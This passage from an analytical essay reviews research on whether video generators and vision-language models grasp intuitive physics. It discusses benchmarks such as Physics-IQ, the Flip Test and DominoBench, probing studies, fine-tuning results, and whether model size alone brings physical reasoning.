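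The researchers call this "case-based" behaviour, since the model seems to imitate a similar training video. To see which features determined similarity, they set pairs of features against each other. They trained one model on red balls and blue squares, then tested it on blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 test cases, it turned the blue balls into squares and the red squares into balls, so it was matching by colour and changing the shape to fit. The full order of priority was colour, size, speed, then shape.

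They conclude that scaling alone is not enough for a generator to discover physical laws. Their evidence is strong for models of this size and scenes this simple, but generators have since grown. LongCat-Video has 13.6 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as their largest model, and commercial generators learn from far more varied footage. A defender of scale could also point to the narrowed gap and argue that with enough video, almost no everyday event would lie outside the training range. A model could then predict such events well without learning a law. On this view, generators should at least do well with ordinary objects in ordinary situations.

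### Comparing generated videos with real ones

Motamed and colleagues tested this with real objects. For their benchmark, Physics-IQ, they filmed 66 experiments from three angles. One experiment used a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A generator receives the start of each video and produces the next five seconds. Its score depends on whether movement occurs in the right place, at the right time and in the right amount, and on how closely the pixels match the real footage.

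The score for where movement happens is the area where both videos show movement, divided by the area where either does. If each video has movement in 100 patches of the picture but they share only 50, the score is 50/150, or 33%. Even real dominoes don't fall the same way each time, so the researchers filmed every experiment twice and counted the agreement between the two recordings as 100%.

The best generator, VideoPoet, scored 29.5%. It scored 20.3% when it started from a single frame, so giving it some of the motion as input added nine points without any change in size. Sora came last of the eight entries on the project's leaderboard, *Physics IQ Benchmark*, below Pika 1.0, which scored 13.0%. Motamed and colleagues found no relation between how realistic a generator's videos looked and how well they matched the real event.

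Later scores are somewhat higher. Among generators that start from one image, the best in the original study scored 22.8%. The top score in Wizwand's April 2026 tally of such generators, *Physical Reasoning on Physics-IQ Single Frame*, was 29.6%.

All these numbers are less trustworthy than they looked. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. Some prompts described the event wrongly, which made a correct continuation impossible. For 59 videos, the score also counted movement unrelated to the experiment. The researchers corrected both faults and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally.

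The rankings of six newer generators, including Sora 2 and Wan 2.2, under the old and new versions of the benchmark had a correlation of only 0.46 (Kendall's τ), so roughly a quarter of the pairs of models changed order. A large generator's modest lead over a small one on the original benchmark could easily come from the prompts or the scoring.

### When a few centimetres change the outcome

Physics-IQ scores each scene separately, so a generator can earn credit for a scene by always showing the most common outcome. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) prevents this by using pairs of nearly identical starting pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a 20-centimetre cube sits near the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in one picture, so it stays, and 2.9 centimetres past the edge in the other, so it falls.

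The 300 pairs cover 25 tasks. Half are simulated and half show realistic scenes, such as a ring thrown at a post or a stack of books that loses its prop. The prompt lists the possible outcomes without indicating which will happen. Two vision-language models judge what each generated video shows. A pair counts as correct only if both models identify the right outcome in both videos, so chance level is 25%.

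These are the shares of pairs that each generator got right, in per cent:

| Generator | Realistic | Simulated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 31.3 | 5.3 | 18.3 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 25.3 | 3.3 | 14.3 |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 24.7 | 3.3 | 14.0 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 22.7 | 5.3 | 14.0 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 22.0 | 5.3 | 13.7 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 16.0 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 17.3 | 3.3 | 10.3 |
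| VPP2 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 11.3 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| LingBot-Video-MoE-30B-A3B | 10.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B-I2V | 9.3 | 2.0 | 5.7 |

Every average is below chance, mainly because the generators usually showed the same outcome for both pictures. When the judges could clearly tell what happened in both videos, this was true of 72% of realistic pairs and 89% of simulated ones. None of the 11 generators solved any of the 15 simulated pairs with a box at the edge of a desk, although the prompt for that task includes the fact that the outcome depends on the overhang.

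Size made little difference. Cosmos3-Super solved 41 of the 300 pairs, and the smaller Cosmos3-Nano solved 32. That gap is only about one standard error, and all of it came from the realistic scenes. Both models solved eight of the simulated pairs, where familiar appearances help less. Cosmos3-Nano, in turn, scored only 0.4 points higher than the older Cosmos-Predict2.5. VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan2.2 with extra training in reasoning, scored the same as the original.

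The strict judging lowers all these scores. In a sample of 600 videos, one judge agreed with human labels 79% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, even a perfect generator would score about 62% (0.79²). This ceiling is still twice the best result on realistic scenes and nearly twelve times the best on simulated ones.

People would presumably misjudge some of the closest cases too, so Luo and colleagues also varied the distance from the tipping point. In one test, they placed an object at four equally spaced positions, with the tipping point between the second and third. A model that can tell which side of the tipping point the object is on should change its prediction only between those two positions. The generators changed theirs about as often at the other two steps. In another test, the researchers moved the object through 30 positions, and the three video generators they tried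 showed nearly the same mix of outcomes from one end to the other, which an inability to judge millimetres can't explain.

The pictures contained enough information. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in words, changed its prediction at 61% of the middle steps but only 15% of the others. Gemini 4 Argon solved 87.3% of the realistic pairs, and 93.3% when it could write code to measure the picture.

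This casts some doubt on the idea that what language models lack is learning from moving images. But the comparison isn't controlled, since the Gemini models differ from the generators in much more than their data, and they only had to name an outcome. The test may also suit them unusually well, because a single still image is enough to determine the answer. Vision-language models stay close to chance on GRASP's videos, where they usually have to follow an object over time.

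### Possible and impossible endings

*PhysTrace* (Yoo, Jung and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether video generators would produce a physically possible ending or an impossible one. It used pairs of videos from IntPhys 2 that are identical until something impossible happens in one of them. For the part where the two videos differ, the researchers averaged their compressed codes, added noise and had a generator remove it. At each step, the procedure also nudged the video towards whichever ending it already resembled more. Three people then judged whether the finished video was physically possible.

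The table gives the share they judged impossible, in per cent, with moderate noise and with pure noise at the start:

| Generator | Parameters | Moderate noise | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 1.3B | 65.3 | 48.0 |
| VideoCrafter2 | 1.4B | 60.9 | 48.3 |
| ModelScope | 1.7B | 70.3 | 47.4 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 2B | 63.1 | 50.5 |
| CogVideoX | 5B | 62.4 | 51.9 |
| LongCat-Video | 13.6B | 65.9 | 49.7 |

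The larger generators showed no sign of favouring possible endings. With pure noise, all six split almost evenly between possible and impossible endings, as a generator with no preference would. The higher rates with moderate noise may partly reflect the blend of two endings, which could itself look wrong. The nudging could also have hidden a weak preference, and the six models differ in design and training as well as size, so this is weaker evidence about size than Kang and colleagues' experiment.

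Yoo and colleagues also built a method for detecting physical violations that outperformed the models they compared it with. A vision-language model describes what each two-second stretch of a video should show, based on a record of earlier events, and another model measures how well the frames match. Using Qwen3.8-27B, the method identified the impossible video in 67.2% of IntPhys 2 pairs, while Qwen3.8-27B alone scored 53.5% when asked directly about one video at a time. Part of that gain may come from comparing two videos rather than judging one. But the same method scored 50.4% without the record of earlier events, so the record added nearly 17 points with no extra parameters in the language model.

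### What a right or wrong video can show

A realistic video is weak evidence that a generator has learned a physical law. Kang and colleagues' models were almost perfect at familiar speeds, and only tests at unfamiliar speeds showed how much the models relied on imitation. In the Flip Test, a video of a box falling off a desk may look natural even though the generator drew the same fall for a box that should have stayed on the desk.

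A test of intuitive physics can also be too strict. *World Models* (2026), a survey, observes that generators capture regularities that go with physical behaviour but don't enforce physical laws as hard constraints. People probably don't either, and they still know that an unsupported box falls. It seems fairer to test whether a prediction changes when something relevant changes and stays the same otherwise. The generators in the Flip Test failed by that standard too.

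A wrong video can also understate what a generator can predict, because the generator may fail to draw an outcome that it predicted correctly. Luo and colleagues checked this by stating the correct outcome in the prompt. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, but it still failed on more than a quarter of the pairs. Some of the wrong videos in any such benchmark must therefore come from poor drawing.

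But drawing can't be the main problem. On simulated pairs, the same generator got 60.7% right when given the outcome and 5.3% when it had to predict it. If it had predicted the right outcomes but drawn them badly, its predictions should still have changed more often at the tipping point than elsewhere, and they didn't.

The reason the generator chooses badly remains uncertain. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that a generator's performance is only a lower bound on its ability. Some evidence supports this, since rewording the instruction raised Veo 3's success rate at completing symmetrical shapes from 8% to 48%. Similarly, a generator might encode how far a box overhangs but not use that information when it draws the next frame. The video would look the same if the generator lacked the information.

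## Is the physical knowledge missing, or present but unused?

When a video language model answers wrongly, we can't tell from the answer whether the model lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it. The same is true when a video generator produces a wrong video.

The difference matters for the size-alone hypothesis. If the knowledge is missing, the model needs something new, such as different training data, a better vision encoder or perhaps more parameters. If the knowledge is there but the model doesn't use it, better training or more reasoning might help where increasing size has not. Reasoning mode raised one model's score on moving liquids by 25 points with no added parameters, which suggests that models can sometimes improve this way.

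"Knowledge" here covers both facts about a scene, such as which side of the barrier the ball ended up on, and general rules, such as "barriers stop balls." A model could have one without the other.

### Probes of the vision encoder

The models Ballout and colleagues tested scored at most 54% on GRASP when asked directly. The researchers also trained probes on nine of these models. They ran each clip through a model, recorded the model's internal activity at a chosen point and averaged it into one list of numbers per clip. They then trained a small network to sort the lists into possible and impossible, using 80% of the clips, and tested it on clips not used in training.

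They probed each model at the end of the vision encoder, after the projection layer and at the last layer of the language model. For that last layer they used two prompts, a short question and a long one that explained what would count as a violation, such as a dropped ball stopping in mid-air.

The probe scored 85.0% at the end of the vision encoder for the 78-billion-parameter InternVL 2.5, 80.2% for the half-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision and 70.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. In all nine models, it scored lower at the language model's last layer with the long prompt than at the end of the encoder. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the encoder captures the violation but the language model fails to use it.

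If they are right, the LLaVA-OneVision result counts against the hypothesis that size alone produces grounded physical reasoning. The smallest version already has enough information for about 80% accuracy, yet the 72-billion-parameter version still answers at chance. Enlarging the language model evidently didn't enable it to use the information the encoder provides.

On the harder videos in IntPhys 2, however, the probes stayed at chance at every point in every model, so there was no sign of information that the language model was failing to use. Other researchers' probes of models trained on video did somewhat better than chance on the same benchmark, which suggests that the multimodal models' vision encoders are missing something.

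### Physics or surface cues?

The 85% is less impressive than it sounds because the training and test clips came from the same 16 scenes. Each scene has 256 clips, and the probe would typically train on about 205 of them. In the scene with the unsupported object, for example, the probe could learn that a patch of the object's colour halfway up the picture goes with the label "impossible". This would not require any knowledge that things fall, and the probe could probably learn the opposite labels just as easily.

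Other details fit this explanation. When Ballout and colleagues plotted the encoder's numbers in two dimensions, the clips clustered by scene, but possible and impossible clips did not separate. A probe could do well on such data by learning a different cue for each scene. The encoders in InternVL 2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision process frames one at a time, so averaging over the frames discards their order. In those models, the probe could use only what was visible in individual frames, not the order of events.

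A stricter test would train the probe on 15 scenes and test it on the sixteenth. The probe should pass only if it uses something common to different violations. An untrained encoder would also be a better baseline than 50%, as it was in the V-JEPA study.

The drop at the language model's last layer is also hard to interpret. That layer prepares the next word of the answer, so it may no longer contain details that earlier layers used. Ballout and colleagues recommend probing layer by layer, which Schulze Buschoff and colleagues did in their study of models that learned to build towers of cubes.

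In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, before any extra training, simple probes could decode from every layer whether a tower was stable and how far its top cube was off-centre. The model's own answers were much less accurate. Training it on the tower tasks hardly changed what could be decoded. So the information was present in every layer, but the model failed to use it.

But these researchers also suspect a shortcut, because a few pixels along the picture's horizontal centre line are enough to determine whether a tower is stable. Their probes show that the model encodes the top cube's position, but not that it represents the rule connecting that position to whether the tower falls.

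### Adding the missing steps one at a time

In *DominoBench*, Ferrara (2026) gave models more and more of the solution to see when they started to succeed. Each problem is a still, side-view picture of ramps, ledges, pendulums, seesaws, dominoes and people on a grid. Someone pushes a ball, and the model has to say who dies in the chain reaction. A physics simulator determines the correct answer.

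The benchmark has 427 pairs of nearly identical pictures. The pictures in each pair differ slightly in one quantity, which changes what happens to one person, whom Ferrara calls the deciding person. In one pair, a small ball drops into the bucket of a seesaw whose spikes hang above someone lying on the ground. The ball outweighs a stone counterweight 1.25 squares wide, so the spikes come down, but if the counterweight is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't tip.

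There are four levels of help:

- **No hint:** the model gets the picture, the rules of the simulated world and the question.
- **Reminder:** the prompt adds that quantitative details could change the outcome.
- **Pointer:** the prompt identifies the deciding step, for example whether the ball can outweigh the counterweight.
- **Calculation:** the prompt explains how to work out that step and gives the numbers needed, but not the answer.

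A model that gives the same answer to both twins scores 50% on the deciding person. To get credit for both twins, it must predict every person's fate correctly in both pictures. These are some of the results on the full benchmark, in per cent:

| Model | Deciding person, no hint | Deciding person, calculation | Both twins, no hint | Both twins, calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 75 | 81 | 40 | 42 |
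| GPT-6-Astra | 75 | 80 | 39 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 85 | 16 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59 | 88 | 13 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59 | 82 | 16 | 34 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 | 79 | 8 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47 | 54 | 4 | 8 |

Without hints, the four Claude models that answered every problem were right 85–90% of the time about the people whose fate was the same in both problems of a pair, so they could evidently follow the general course of a chain reaction. But in at least half the pairs, they gave identical answers to both problems, missing the change that mattered. They were also overconfident. When they put the deciding person's chance of death at 80% or more, or 20% or less, they were right only 59–63% of the time.

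Three Claude models answered at every level of help on a subset of 124 pictures. They also answered a text-only version, in which exact coordinates replaced the picture. Their accuracy on the deciding person, in per cent, was:

| Model and input | No hint | Reminder | Pointer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, picture | 59 | 60 | 65 | 91 |
| Opus 5.5, text | 64 | 60 | 68 | 86 |
| Sonnet 5.5, picture | 58 | 60 | 73 | 86 |
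| Sonnet 5.5, text | 60 | 66 | 70 | 86 |
| Haiku 5.5, picture | 57 | 59 | 59 | 82 |
| Haiku 5.5, text | 60 | 53 | 61 | 79 |

Without hints, giving models exact coordinates raised their scores by at most 6 points, so misreading the picture explains few of the errors. Telling a model where to look helped Sonnet 5.5 but made little difference to Haiku 5.5. Large gains came only when the hint included the calculation, which brought most frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to between 80% and 92%.

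This is fairly good evidence that rules can be present but unused. Models that score nearly full marks in undergraduate mechanics have surely learned how to compare turning forces on a seesaw, yet they often don't make the comparison until someone writes it out.

However, the calculation not only reminds the models of the rule but also gives them numbers that no still picture shows, such as the speed of a ball when it reaches a ledge. Ferrara didn't measure how well models estimate these numbers on their own, so some of the gain may come from being given them. The two GPT-6 models must have estimated many of them reasonably well to reach 75% without hints. It is unclear why they then gained so little from the calculation and finished below GPT-5.6-Sol.

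The calculation was not always enough. With it, Claude models reached only 61–68% on pendulums, and on balls launched over a wall they did no better than their best results without it. In both cases the calculation branches, because what happens at one point determines what to work out next.

DominoBench is also closer to textbook physics than to intuitive physics. Few people could tell by eye whether a counterweight 1.25 or 1.5 squares wide would hold, though Ferrara didn't test any people. A model could fail the benchmark and still predict that unsupported objects fall.

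### Finding a calculation and carrying it out

The sizes of the open models are public, so we can roughly check how much size contributes. The table shows their scores for the deciding person on the 124 pictures, in per cent. The last column gives the largest share of answers, at any level of help, that were unfinished or unreadable and so counted as wrong.

| Model | No hint | Calculation | Unusable answers |
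|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52 | 50 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 53 | 44 | 48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 45 | 56 | 23 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 50 | 65 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47 | 82 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 69 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60 | 73 | 1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45 | 69 | 2 |

Without hints, accuracy shows no clear relation to model size, and most of these models score close to chance. When given the calculation, the three small models stay near or below chance, while all the larger ones in the table do clearly better. Size therefore seems to help models carry out a calculation, but it is less clear that it helps them find the right one.

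Even the first half of that conclusion needs care. Among the larger models, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen did best and the 38-billion-parameter InternVL did no better than Gemma, so differences other than size matter too. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct also failed largely because it kept writing until it ran out of space. Ferrara reports that 43% of its answers went unfinished. If that share applies to its answers with the calculation, it was right in about three-quarters of those it completed (0.44 / 0.57). Those may have been the easier questions, but the model could evidently do some of the arithmetic. Unfinished answers don't explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 50%, because it finished nearly all of them.

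The frontier models have become better at finding the calculation. Without hints, GPT-6.1-Sol correctly identified the deciding person 16 percentage points more often than GPT-5.6-Sol. This gain can't be attributed to size either, because OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes.

### Weak links between seeing and predicting

A model that has the relevant knowledge but struggles to combine it might see a scene correctly, answer simple questions about motion and still predict the outcome badly. *Does Physics Knowledge Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Bagdonaviciute and Vineet, 2025) looked for this pattern in six models. In its main test, a video stops early and the model has to predict whether an object will reach a target, such as a red cone reaching a yellow mat.

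They added five true-or-false subtests for each video. Three tested perception, such as whether a wall in the cone's path has a hole in it. The other two tested physical understanding, such as which way the cone will move next. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a model predicted the outcome correctly when it had passed all the subtests of one kind than when it had failed at least one:

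| Model | Perception | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| o1 | +3.2 | +11.5 |
| VideoLLaVA 7B | −2.5 | +8.8 |
| VideoLLaVA-Next 7B | +2.5 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +3.4 | −3.7 |
| InternVL 4B | −2.4 | −1.1 |

Most of the differences are small, and some are negative. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that perception and physics are separate skills in the models and don't combine into an understanding of causes.

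That may be true, but the data provide little evidence about it. Even GPT-4o, the best of the six, predicted only 54.7% of outcomes correctly, so most of its correct predictions could have been lucky guesses, which subtest results can't predict. Guessing would also be enough to pass both physics questions a quarter of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and VideoLLaVA 7B passed them on 25–26% of the videos. For those models, passing is probably weak evidence of whether they understood the motion.

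The largest difference in the table, 11.5 points for o1, suggests the opposite. It is about five standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. At least one of the stronger models did better at prediction when it understood the parts, although a tendency to favour "true" or "false" could also explain the link between its answers.

Models show a clearer gap between seeing and judging when they are given photographs of wooden towers. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus were much better than smaller models at naming a tower's colours from top to bottom. But both were only slightly better than chance at judging whether the tower was stable, and only GPT-4V's lead over chance was statistically significant. People averaged only about 66% on the stability question.

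### Knowing a law without applying it

Suppose a block starts sliding at speed *v* and friction brings it to rest. The stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is friction and g is gravity. Mass doesn't appear in the formula, because a heavier block has more energy to lose but also meets more friction. Someone who knows this should say that doubling the mass leaves the distance unchanged, whether the question asks for a ratio or for metres.

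Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026) put both kinds of question to Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*. When the models were asked by what factor an outcome would change, Gemini matched the correct law on 86% of the questions where the outcome does change, and Qwen3-VL on 84%. Both models correctly answered that the outcome would stay the same on all 87 questions where it does.

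The researchers then asked the models to measure the outcome, a distance in metres, from a video with one known length for scale. They did this before and after a change that should not affect the distance. Gemini's answers changed by more than 10% in 95% of cases and Qwen's in 77%, typically by about a factor of two. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the law but don't apply it when they have to give a measurement.

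Another of their tests suggests a less interesting explanation. When they rewrote a reference length in different units, such as 10 millimetres instead of 1 centimetre, at most 30% of the answers stayed the same, and at least 40% were off by more than a factor of two. Since rewording a question can change the answer this much, giving the block a new mass may have had a similar effect without the model drawing any conclusion about mass. The law is clearly present in the models as a statement about ratios, but their measurements may be too unstable to reflect it.

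Tan and colleagues also measured how much models use the length they are given. Suppose a video shows a rolling ball and the question gives the ball's diameter. If every length in the question is multiplied by 20, the video still fits, and the ball's speed in metres per second should also be 20 times larger. They summarise each model's response as a slope *s*, where multiplying the lengths by *α* multiplies the answer by roughly *α*ˢ. The slope is 1 if a model fully uses the given length and 0 if it ignores it. Across eight models, the typical slope ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. With a slope of 0.7, lengths ten times larger make the answer only about five times larger.

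The eight included three sizes of Qwen3-VL. The accuracy scores here, out of 100, give partial credit for answers that are close:

| Qwen3-VL | True lengths | Lengths ÷ 100 | Lengths × 100 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 27.3 | 20.6 | 24.7 | 0.71 |
| 32B | 40.1 | 17.1 | 18.4 | 0.83 |
| 235B | 43.5 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 0.71 |

With true lengths, the largest model scored 16 points higher than the smallest. With lengths a hundred times too small, its lead was only 3 points, and with lengths a hundred times too large, it did slightly worse than the smallest. The slope also did not rise steadily with model size. Much of the larger models' advantage may therefore come from knowing how big and fast familiar things usually are, rather than from measuring what is in the video.

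### Fine-tuning as a remedy

If models already have most of what they need, a little extra training should improve them a lot. Balazadeh, Ataei and colleagues, in *Physics Context Builders*, fine-tuned PaliGemma, a model with 3 billion parameters, on simulated scenes. Its accuracy at judging whether a stack of objects would stay up rose from 39.1% to 87.6%, compared with 59.6% for GPT-4o. On questions about how a series of collisions would have gone if one object had been absent, the fine-tuned model scored 68.4% and GPT-4o scored 18.7%. A small model can do these tasks after the right training, so it didn't need more parameters to do them.

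The kind of training mattered. When Balazadeh and colleagues trained the model only to describe the stacks, its descriptions became perfect but its judgements of stability didn't improve. If the model already had knowledge of which stacks fall, better perception didn't lead it to use that knowledge.

Fine-tuned copies of the small model also served as assistants, describing a scene in words for a larger model. With these descriptions, GPT-4o's accuracy on stacks rose from 59.6% to 85.1%, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro also reached about 85%. The three models' similar scores suggest that their accuracy depended mostly on the descriptions. Accuracy rose by 1.7 to 9.5 points on the questions about absent objects, where a model has to reason further from the description.

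The researchers have only thin evidence for their claim that the transfer to real photographs succeeded. They tested just 20 photographs, and the fine-tuned model judged 65% of the real stacks correctly, the same as before fine-tuning. With the descriptions, GPT-4o improved from 55% to 70%, a gain of three photographs, while Gemini did slightly worse.

Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, examined transfer more closely. They fine-tuned the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL on 10,000 pictures of either simulated towers or pyramids of blocks. The task was to predict whether a tower would fall, or whether any block in a pyramid would fall if a red one were missing.

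The 7-billion-parameter model started near chance and reached 61–91% accuracy on the kinds of picture it was trained on. Models trained on towers of two to four blocks scored 68–83% on new towers of those heights, better than people did overall. They also stayed above their starting accuracy on towers of up to seven blocks, though accuracy fell as the towers got taller.

Their skill didn't extend much further. On photographs of real towers, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on short towers beat chance only on those with four blocks. Training on towers didn't help with pyramids, nor did training on pyramids help with towers, even though removing the red block from the smallest pyramid leaves a question about just two blocks.

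Training on a mixture of towers and pyramids worked well for both and helped somewhat with the photographs. The same model could therefore learn both skills, but it needed varied training. A model trained on people's judgements, which were correct only 63.5% of the time, did better on the photographs than one trained on the correct answers, perhaps because it relied less on cues specific to the simulation. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues note that larger models might transfer better, but the later tower study found little transfer at 32 billion parameters either.

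The best evidence that training can bring out unused knowledge comes from Tan and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL without correct answers. They asked it a question once, then trained it to scale that answer in proportion when the lengths in the question changed. If it first answered 38.4 centimetres per second, its target was 768 when the lengths were 20 times larger, whether or not 38.4 was right.

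On simulated videos of sliding blocks, which were not in the training data, the slope rose from 0.66 to 0.94 and accuracy from 20.8 to 30.0. On a separate benchmark with cars, people and boats, accuracy rose from 17.1 to 23.4, close to the 23.9 reached by training on exact answers. Since the model itself had produced every measurement in the targets, the improvement must have come mainly from better use of the lengths in the question. The training helped most when those lengths were far from their usual values, and on the separate benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points when they were half their true size.
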